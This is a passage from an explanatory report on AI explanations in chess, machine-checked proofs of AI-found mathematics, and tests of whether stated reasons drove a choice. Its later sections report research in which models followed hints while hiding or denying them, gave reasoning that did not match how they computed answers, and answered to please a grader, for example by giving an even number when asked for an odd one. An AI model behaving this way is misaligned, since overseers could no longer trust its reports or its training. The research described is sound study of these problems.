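The first drafts of the plans helped both models a lot, though slightly less than the tree did. With the revised plans, o3 did as well as it had with the tree, and gpt-oss-120b did better. But when gpt-oss-120b wrote the plans, revision made them worse by adding long and often incorrect analysis.

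The names of concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", didn't help o3 and helped gpt-oss-120b less than a third as much as the tree did. They indicate what sort of idea to look for but not which piece to move. When o3 expanded the names into advice, gpt-oss-120b's score rose to 0.475, partly because o3 added specific moves of its own.

Thirty university students then tried 30 puzzles from Murray Chandler's *Chess Tactics for Kids*. Each student solved ten without help, ten with the book's explanation and ten with a plan written by o3. Cui and colleagues rotated the puzzles so that each one appeared equally often in each of the three conditions. The best possible score was 0.722.

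| Students | No help | Book | Plan by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, against the engine's top reply | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| All, against the worst of three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| Rated 800 or below, worst of three | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 |
| Rated 1301–2000, worst of three | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 |

Both the book's explanations and o3's plans helped students. Students did slightly better with the book once the opponent could leave the main line (0.531 versus 0.513), but this difference is small compared with the spread of scores among students, about 0.12. The style of the advice may matter. For one puzzle, the book explains in a single sentence that White can give up the queen for a piece because a knight fork wins the queen back. o3's plan lists three replies and mistakes the black knight that White captures for a pawn. No student received a move tree, so the finding that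 words usually convey less than the tree comes only from language models.

The students could also see the advice as they played, and nobody checked whether they solved new puzzles better afterwards, so they may have followed the advice without learning from it. Press and Golubev adapted Cui and colleagues' method to their own test, and the resulting explanations scored 2.4%, less than Fable 5's 3.1% from direct questions. A plan can help a player win one position without being useful in others, and a player may still be unsure what to do in a particular game after learning a motif that holds in hundreds of them.

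### A language model that plays and explains

In these projects, one system picks the move and another explains it. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) combines the two tasks in QUEEN, a small language model connected to Leela, a strong chess network whose activations it can use as it writes. QUEEN recommends a move, gives the line of play it expects next, and explains both in prose.

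QUEEN first learned to answer simple questions about the board, and then to imitate explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It then improved over seven rounds of training on its own analysis. In each round, it explained a position and the positions after three promising moves. Another language model merged these into one explanation of why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. The merged explanation became training material for the next round if Stockfish rated the new line at least as highly as the old one at the point where they diverged.

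Over the seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730, and the best general-purpose model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 2201.

QUEEN's reasons are less reliable than its moves. In 1,000 ordinary positions, its recommended move was acceptable 97.1% of the time, meaning that it reduced winning chances by less than ten percentage points. The whole line was free of larger mistakes only 66.6% of the time. So in about three positions out of ten, QUEEN supported a sound move with a line that contained a serious mistake. A student who checked only the move with an engine would find that it was sound, and might then learn something false from the line.

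QUEEN's prose is weaker still. It scored 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 for describing chess ideas appropriately and without making things up, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the judge, and no human players rated the explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that QUEEN's errors about chess ideas persist across training rounds because the process checks moves but not descriptions.

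QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's move and make up a reason afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it differed from Leela's first choice 53.8% of the time. This doesn't show that the reasons it gives determine its choice. QUEEN writes its explanation before it states the move, so the explanation could influence the choice, but the model could also favor a particular move from the start and write an explanation to fit. When it discusses alternatives, it imitates explanations from its training that came from a search, but it doesn't carry out that search before answering.

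### A good reason that isn't the engine's

A motif that predicts which positions are good can justify a move even if it played no part in how the engine found that move. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a 2026 survey of chess research, therefore treats the usefulness of an explanation and the faithfulness of the reasoning as separate things to evaluate.

Schut and colleagues say the mathematical reason AlphaZero chooses a line is that each move in it has the highest estimated value for the player making it. They add that there may be many conceptual explanations for the same choice. Press and Golubev's results fit this. When they chose at random among the motifs that fitted the sample positions, the scores for four language models were about as high as with BinProp's own ranking. Several reasons can account for a move about equally well, so a reason that accounts for it isn't necessarily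 the cause.

In one experiment, four versions of AlphaZero went through the same kind of training separately. According to ChessBase, two of them preferred a knight move in a well-known opening, with probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9% before any search. The other two preferred an equally good pawn move, with 89.2% and 85.8%. A coach could give sound reasons for the knight move, but those reasons apply equally to all four versions, so they can't explain why only two preferred it. The difference presumably came from chance events in training.

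Looking inside an engine's network isn't enough to show whether people can learn its reasons. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, closer to where it chooses a move. Even an easily detected concept might not affect the move, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the move changes. Schut and colleagues did this for concepts that people had already named, and found that strengthening a vector could change AlphaZero's play. That result leaves open whether the new concepts they taught to grandmasters have the same influence.

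For a player who wants to win more games, a justification may be enough. It still has to give a reason why the move is good, and Press and Golubev rely on an engine to decide which positions are good. For Go, they use KataGo, which can give itself a high chance of winning when its loss is already unavoidable. A motif that matched KataGo's scores in such positions would pass the test but teach people to favor losing positions.

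## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

A chess motif is only as reliable as the engine scores behind it, whereas a mathematical proof depends on definitions and rules of logic, and a computer can check every step. A *proof assistant* is a program for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for such a check. AI systems now write many of these proofs, including proofs of some theorems that people had tried to prove for decades. A successful check shows that the theorem is true as written, but not whether it means what readers think it means, why it holds, or whether an algorithm it describes is the best one.

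### Statement, proof and kernel

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the results below, the formal statement says roughly:

for all whole numbers m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even.

The file also has to define "even". A number m is even if some whole number a satisfies m = a + a. For the proof, call the two halves a and b, propose a + b as half of the sum, and show that

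(a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b)

by applying the basic laws of addition one at a time.

People rarely write out all these steps themselves. They use search programs to fill them in, or ask an AI to write the whole proof. It doesn't matter if those programs are enormous and full of errors, because a small program called the *kernel* checks whether each step they produce follows from the rules of logic. As with an optimisation solver's certificate, users have to trust the checker but not the program that found the proof.

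People relying on a Lean proof also have to make sure that nobody has bypassed the kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step. Lean lets authors mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and add their own axioms, and an axiom that 0 = 1 would let them prove anything. In November 2026 a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt one of OpenAI's Lean proofs to look for such problems. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that the rebuild took about four hours and found no unfinished proofs or extra axioms, and that every step had gone through the kernel.

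### Any valid proof will do

The delivery planner's interest in fees mattered because feasible tours differ in length. But two valid proofs of a theorem establish the same thing, and Lean's logic treats them as equal. An AI might choose a proof because it found that one first, or because the proof cites earlier papers by the AI's maker. The theorem is true either way, so people can accept it without knowing why the AI chose that proof.

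Readers also don't need to know how many attempts failed, because failures on other problems don't weaken a checked proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. By contrast, if a drug company ran 4,000 trials and published 372 successes, readers would suspect that many were luck.

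This applies only to the proof. If the theorem is that a certain program works, people may want to run that program, and then it matters which program the system picked.

### The sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of numbers, with a proof that it works. They specify only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement because an empty list has no items that could be out of order. The proof is valid and very short.

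The obvious repair is to add requirements, but the first one that comes to mind may not be enough:

| The output must | A program that passes | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| be in ascending order | returns an empty list | nothing |
| also contain the same values as the input | drops repeated values | 1, 3 |
| also contain each value as often as the input does | tries every order until one is ascending | 1, 3, 3 |

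Any two programs that meet the third specification will return the same list, since only one ascending list contains the right numbers the right number of times. But the specification doesn't limit how long a program takes. The program in the last row can need up to 20! attempts for a list of 20 numbers, which would take 77 years at a billion attempts per second. And if the list contains customers, sorted by surname, two customers called Smith can appear in either order. A program could always put a particular one of them first and still have a valid proof.

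Statements in pure mathematics can go wrong in the same way. A theorem about all objects of a certain kind is trivially true if a mistake in the definition means no such object exists. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

How hard that is to confirm depends on the statement. One of the October results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Its proof takes 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so there is little room to rig the statement. A reader who knows Lean can check a statement that short. Checking is harder when a statement depends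 on many new definitions, since a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means.

David Harvey of UNSW Sydney, an expert on fast multiplication, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that a Lean proof of OpenAI's multiplication result would greatly increase his confidence, provided that a Lean expert had checked the definitions and the main statement. The expert's check can't be fully automated, because proving that the formal statement matches what people meant would require a formal version of what they meant, and somebody would have to check that too.

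### Proofs that convince without explaining

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditional proofs are *surveyable*, meaning a mathematician can go through the whole argument and see that it works. Nobody could do that with Appel and Haken's proof, and Tymoczko thought relying on the computer made the theorem partly a matter of experiment.

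Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that a proof they can't survey is still a proof. Proof assistants strengthen Teller's position. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that a proof assistant could check in full. This left much less reason to doubt the theorem, but it did little to explain why four colours are enough. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy had reflected a desire for human understanding more than doubt about the theorem.

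The philosopher Mark Steiner had tried to say in 1978 what makes some proofs explanatory. One of his examples is the formula

1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2.

One proof that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 is by induction. The formula holds for n = 1. If it holds for some n, adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, so it also holds for n + 1. Another proof is to write the sum forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1).

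A kernel accepts both proofs. The second also shows that the result depends on the top row rising by the same amount at each step as the bottom row falls. The trick therefore works for 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, where all four columns add up to 18 and the sum is 36. It fails for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8, where the columns add up to 9, 6, 6 and 9. In Steiner's view, an explanatory proof relies on a property that characterises the objects it is about, so that one can see how the result would change with different objects.

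Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that a proof is explanatory only as an answer to a particular why-question. Steiner's test is still useful for judging proofs by AI systems, because it checks whether the reader could predict what happens in a different case.

### A counterexample that came before its explanation

A *polynomial map* takes several numbers and returns several numbers, using only addition and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small volumes near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point, meaning that different inputs there give different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

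In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that this is false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5. With p = 1 + xy and q = 4 + 3xy, the map is

F(x, y, z) = (p³z + y²pq, y + 3xp²z + 3xy²q, 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Anyone can check by hand that F(0, 0, −1/4) and F(1, −3/2, 13/2) both equal (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map isn't invertible. A slightly longer calculation shows that its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and mentions that Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

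Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a map like this can have degree 18, which allows 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. Each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao says that the map looks like a "massive miracle" in this form, and he considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find one.

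His article then builds the map from polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, so the map isn't reversible as a whole.

Multiplying the linear polynomial by the quadratic is still reversible near each point if the two never share a root. A small change to the inputs then moves the roots only a little, so it remains clear which root came from the linear polynomial. Tao keeps the roots apart with an equation that also fixes the scale of the two polynomials.

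These polynomials have too many coefficients for a map in three dimensions, so Tao restricts the cubics to a three-dimensional slice. The corresponding inputs must then be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. There are essentially three types of slice to try, and only one works. Tao confirms this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

By Steiner's test, this explains a lot. Someone who has followed it can see why three points collide (the third is (−1, 3/2, 13/2)) and where the construction would fail if the linear polynomial and the quadratic could share a root. Only the choice of slice remains partly unexplained. Tao's construction produces both the terms of the map and their coefficients, while *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach and finds simple properties that account for which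 terms appear but not for their coefficients.

Tao's geometry justifies the answer, but it doesn't show how Fable found the map.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

People obtained both a certificate and an explanation for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture within days of its announcement. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed it while studying how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits (0 or 1) and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the change in the value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

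f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial varies much at all, at least one bit must have substantial influence, however many bits there are.

This matters because such a polynomial gives the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" to a question about a string of bits. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the rest hardly matter. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer for most strings from relatively few bits.

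The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof on the third day of a run of its research system, which used a non-public Anthropic model, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers then worked through it. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) presents the argument in four main steps and connects each to earlier mathematics. The paper proves a slightly weaker result than the one Lean checked, because the details that give the best numbers also make the main ideas harder to follow.

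In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) accepted the result because the proof had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it and understood it. He did not yet understand it himself, but expected to study it later.

These readers were unusually well prepared. The same four had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August, and they used Anthropic's public models to help them read the full proof. Other proofs have been much harder to read. OpenAI's October release included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and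 called its central construction "alien craziness". Harvey worked very hard on the multiplication paper for two weeks and understood only a small fraction of it, even though it builds on his own algorithm.

### An optimal algorithm needs a second theorem

Optimality is a separate claim for algorithms too. OpenAI's model improved the algorithm for the Fourier transform in October 2026, and in November the model proved how far anyone could improve the algorithm.

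The Fourier transform turns N samples of a signal, such as a sound, into N numbers that describe the frequencies in it. Each output is a weighted sum of all the samples, so calculating them separately takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, saves work by reusing partial sums. A close relative of the Fourier transform turns four numbers a, b, c and d into

a + b + c + d, a − b + c − d, a + b − c − d and a − b − c + d.

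Calculating these separately takes 12 additions and subtractions. Calculating a + b, a − b, c + d and c − d first leaves only one more operation for each output, for a total of 8. In general the FFT takes about N log N operations, and for six decades nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary.

In October OpenAI published an algorithm that takes slightly fewer. Aaronson gives the new growth rate as roughly N(log N)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". This showed that N log N wasn't the best possible, but left open what was. Then on 24 November OpenAI proved two further theorems:

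- Some method needs at most about N(log N)^(1/2 + ε) operations, where ε can be any positive number, however small.
- Every method needs at least a constant times N(log N)^(1/2) operations.

The first theorem shows what is achievable and the second limits what any method can achieve, as with the workshop's plan and its bound. The gap between them is smaller than any fixed power of log N. Maier explains that the two proofs use different ideas. The first constructs a method, while the second shows that any circuit with too few operations could be turned into a matrix with a structure that the Fourier transform rules out. A person can follow an algorithm without following the second kind of proof, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that the argument for a method may be longer than the method.

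Lean checked both theorems, and each gives some protection against mistakes in the definitions. If an error in the definition of a circuit meant that no circuit could compute the Fourier transform, the claim that every such circuit needs many operations would be trivially true. The first theorem rules this out by showing that suitable circuits exist. Ikesan also tried changing the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the check correctly rejected the altered version.

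### Optimal among which methods?

The November result covers *linear circuits*, in which each operation multiplies two available numbers by constants and adds the results. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that N log N operations are necessary if none of the constants is larger than 1 in absolute value. Both theorems are true, so the faster circuits must use larger constants. The FFT has the best possible growth rate only under Morgenstern's restriction.

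Neither theorem accounts for data movement, which often takes longer than arithmetic on real computers, or for the rounding errors that very large constants can cause. With a million samples, the new result reduces a factor of about 20 (log N) to about 4.5 (its square root). Maier therefore estimates that the best possible implementation would be at most four to five times faster, before counting any overhead. He expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT. An engineer who heard only that the FFT "is not optimal" might waste months trying to replace it.

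### When experts guess the optimum

No one has yet proved that the fastest known method for multiplying integers is the fastest possible. As Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, people believed for millennia that the method taught in school was the fastest, until a 23-year-old student found a better one in 1960. Researchers kept improving on it, and in 2021 Harvey and van der Hoeven published a method that takes about n log n steps for numbers of n bits. According to Harvey, experts widely believed that this was the best possible.

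OpenAI's October algorithm takes about n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps. In the first version of the paper, ε is 2^−182, or about 1.6 × 10^−55. For any number that a computer could store, this would save less than one part in 10^50, even without overhead. *What AI math is like* (2026) calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its growth rate is impressive but its overhead is too large for practical use. Harvey still considers the improvement enormous, since for large enough numbers it exceeds all the gains since 1971 combined. He suggests the name "exponent of integer multiplication" for the smallest power of log n that any method can achieve. The October result puts that exponent below 1 but doesn't determine it, and *What AI math is like* notes that the algorithm is already not optimal.

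Many experts had expected too little progress on integers and too much on matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ steps by the standard method, and researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues say with extreme confidence that the true exponent was 2. OpenAI reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October, and in November proved that no method can do better.

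### Constructions without a matching bound

Isaac Newton thought that at most 12 equal balls could touch another ball of the same size without overlapping, while David Gregory suspected that 13 could. An arrangement of 12 is easy to build, but nobody proved that 13 is impossible until 1953. Mathematicians call this maximum the *kissing number* and study it in higher dimensions too, but they know it exactly for only a few dimensions.

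*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found an arrangement of 593 balls in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. A computer can check almost instantly that none of the 175,528 pairs of balls overlap. But the arrangement shows only that the answer is at least 593. The best upper bound was 868, and the researchers had no way to use AlphaEvolve to prove strong upper bounds.

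Mikhail Ganzhinov, a mathematician who has improved the kissing number records in several other dimensions, told HIIT that the record for dimension 11 was still quite weak and could probably go well beyond 600 (*Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*). In 2026 Together AI still listed dimension 11 among the unsolved cases.

AI systems can also help rule out better solutions. *Kochen–Specker sets* are collections of directions in space that physicists use to show that the results of quantum measurements can't all be fixed in advance. In *Climbing the SkyLadder*, Ganesh (2026) had an AI agent search for the smallest set in three dimensions. The search showed that any such set has at least 25 directions, one more than the previous bound. John Conway and Simon Kochen had found a set with 31, so the minimum lies between 25 and 31.

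To rule out sets of 24, the agent's programs had to account for 1,748,733 possible structures. Missing even one could make the conclusion wrong, so Ganesh doesn't rely on these programs. Separate checkers confirm that the search covered every case, and Lean proves that these checkers are sound. Readers still have to trust Lean itself, the mathematical specification and the handling of the certificate files, among other things.

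Sometimes a solution is found long before anyone proves that it is the best possible. In 1979 Walter Trump found a way to pack 11 squares of side 1 into a larger square of side about 3.877. The Squares Project's *11 Unit Squares in a Square* lists a proof from 2026 that no smaller square can hold them. For the 47 years in between, people could check that Trump's packing worked without knowing whether a better one existed.

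## Finding out what actually decided the choice

To find out whether a reason played a part in a choice, someone has to change that reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the choice changes. The test works even on systems whose inner workings nobody can read, though the results are easy to misinterpret.

### Changing one reason at a time

Suppose the delivery planner prints its message that the route avoids roadworks on the ring road, but the dispatcher suspects that it actually chose the route to avoid the toll-road fee. She can rerun the planner on the same morning's data, once without the roadworks and once without the fee.

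| Without the roadworks | Without the fee | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| tour changes | tour stays the same | The roadworks decided it, and the message was faithful |
| tour stays the same | tour changes | The fee decided it, and the message was at most a justification |
| tour changes | tour changes | The planner needed both reasons, and the message left one out |
| tour stays the same | tour stays the same | Either reason was enough alone, or something else decided it |

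To resolve the last case, she can remove both at once. If the tour changes only then, either reason would have been enough.

Removing a suspected reason may leave the choice unchanged even when that reason decided it. Suppose the planner picks the tour with the highest fees and uses length only to break ties. If that tour is also the shortest, setting all fees to zero makes every tour tie, so the planner returns the same tour and fees seem not to matter. The dispatcher learns more by moving the fee from the road past the school to the road past the bakery. Going to the bakery first lengthens the tour from 187 km to 191 km, so if the planner now puts the bakery first, a preference for short tours can't explain the choice.

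Many systems also involve chance, and a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The experimenter then has to compare frequencies:

effect = P(choice, with the reason present) − P(choice, with the reason absent).

If the planner picks a tour in 90 of 100 runs with the fee and 30 of 100 without it, the fee's effect is 60 percentage points. The effect may be different for other maps or fees.

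### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

Language models readily give reasons for their answers. Many also write intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. The model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so these steps can affect the answer. But they don't necessarily include everything that affects the answer.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a few solved examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the correct answer in every example was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question too, and wrote plausible steps leading to it. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting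 biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that an expert favours a certain answer. When the hint switched the model to the suggested answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

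Some models go further than leaving the hint out and deny seeing one. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models did this while demonstrably using the hint.

Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked at pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. If a model answers "yes" to both and gives a tidy argument each time, it can't have reached both answers by comparing the same two lengths. Models that reason at length did this less often than others, but none avoided it entirely.

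### When a switched answer is only noise

In hint tests, a model can switch to the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. A model that ignores hints and guesses at random among four options would still appear to follow the hint 3/16 of the time, or about 19%, because it misses the hinted answer on the first try with probability 3/4 and picks it on the second with probability 1/4. Its chain of thought would never mention the hint, so a careless experimenter would record all of these cases as unfaithful.

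One remedy is to ask each question many times. If experimenters select the questions with the largest apparent effects, they also need to measure those effects again in fresh runs, because some of the questions will have stood out by luck. Guan, Wang and colleagues released a filtering method for such tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), which makes the estimates less sensitive to questions where noise dominates.

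*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If a hint leads a model to try option C first, and the model then works through C and finds it convincing, the written steps may have produced the answer even though they don't reveal why the model started with C. The explanation is incomplete, which is a serious fault if it omits a toll fee but a minor one if it omits the order of the options.

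The hints in these tests are also so simple that a model can follow them without writing anything down, as *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, points out. A model that needs a long calculation to use a clue will probably leave traces of it. So the low percentages in hint tests are strong evidence that a chain of thought can leave out a simple influence, but much weaker evidence that a model could carry out a complicated scheme without writing about it.

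### Editing the steps

Another way to test a chain of thought is to change its text. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and the total is 408. An experimenter changes 340 to 350 and lets the model continue. If it answers 418, the answer depends on the written step. If it still answers 408, it may have corrected the mistake, or it may have computed the answer without needing the written steps.

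Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2023. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes them as cutting the model's reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it. Paraphrasing checks whether the exact wording carries information beyond its ordinary meaning. When the answer stayed the same without the reasoning, Lanham and colleagues concluded that the model had written the reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and then fell.

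But a more capable model can answer more questions without help. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) argues that the measure may reflect this ability rather than any fault in the reasoning. A person who already knows that 17 × 24 is 408, for example, can still write out an honest calculation. The paper found that the scores closely followed the models' accuracy, and that reordering the answer options could change a score by 73 percentage points.

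Later work suggests that no single score describes a model's faithfulness. *Lie to Me* cites findings that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. It also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one type of hint, a suggestion from the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how a model's thinking can diverge from its final answer, so someone who reads only the answer may miss an influence that the thinking mentions.

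### Looking for the options a model considered

Text is an indirect record of what happened inside a model, so researchers have tried to read the activations instead, as with the concept vectors in AlphaZero. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyme. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

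When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", the line ended in "green". The patterns therefore influenced what the model wrote. They represented candidate endings, and the model wrote the rest of the line to reach the one it had chosen.

This is unusually direct evidence about why the model chose one word rather than another, because it reveals an alternative that the model itself had available. However, suppressing "rabbit" shows only that the pattern caused the ending, not why the model chose it over "habit".

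In the same study, Claude gave a correct justification that wasn't the reason it chose its answer. To add 36 and 59, it combined two calculations, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, which also gives 95.

These readings have limits. The researchers traced the steps through a simplified substitute for the model, which can differ from the original, and they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person also has to decide that a certain pattern means "rabbit". And if nobody finds a pattern for a third word, the model may still have represented it as a candidate in a form the method doesn't detect.

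### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

Like the planner whose best-paid tour was also the shortest, a language model could behave the same way for either of two reasons. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, which often comes from an automated *grader*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to do what they want behaves just like one that tries to get a high score.

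In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI try to separate the two. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

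The simplest experiment is to tell the model in the prompt what the grader wants, and this sometimes works. The researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but included a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. In other cases, models recognised the setup as a test. One chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward this, so a choice that looked loyal to users was actually a sign that the model was trying to please the grader.

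The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. For each set of invented facts, they generated about 4,600 fake articles, memos, textbooks and other documents that treated those facts as true. One invented fact was that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to a certain coding style. The documents described what the grader or someone else preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might then have copied the behaviour.

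Teaching a model one such belief wasn't enough to reveal its motive. A model that adopts a style after learning that the grader likes it may be using it to please the grader, or may have inferred that users like it too. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law preferred a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, so it adopted the style. The test had to put the two parties' preferences in conflict, just as moving the toll fee to the bakery road puts the fee in conflict with length.

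### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In Python, a programmer can build a list with a *for-loop*, which adds items one at a time, or with a *comprehension*, which does it in a single expression. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained a second copy on the reverse. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

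grader gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions.

A model that always follows the grader's preference uses comprehensions 100% of the time in the first copy and never in the second, so its gap is +100 points. One that always follows the users' preference scores −100. A model that uses comprehensions out of habit, regardless of who prefers them, scores 0 because it uses them equally often in both copies.

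The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mostly reports the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of R/(1 − R), because near 0% and 100% even a large change in the odds moves the percentage only slightly. For example, a rise from 90% to 99% is only nine points, but it increases the odds from 9:1 to 99:1.

The researchers also tested single against double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. They chose matters of style so that the tasks would give the model no strong reason to prefer either option. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which they expected to matter least.

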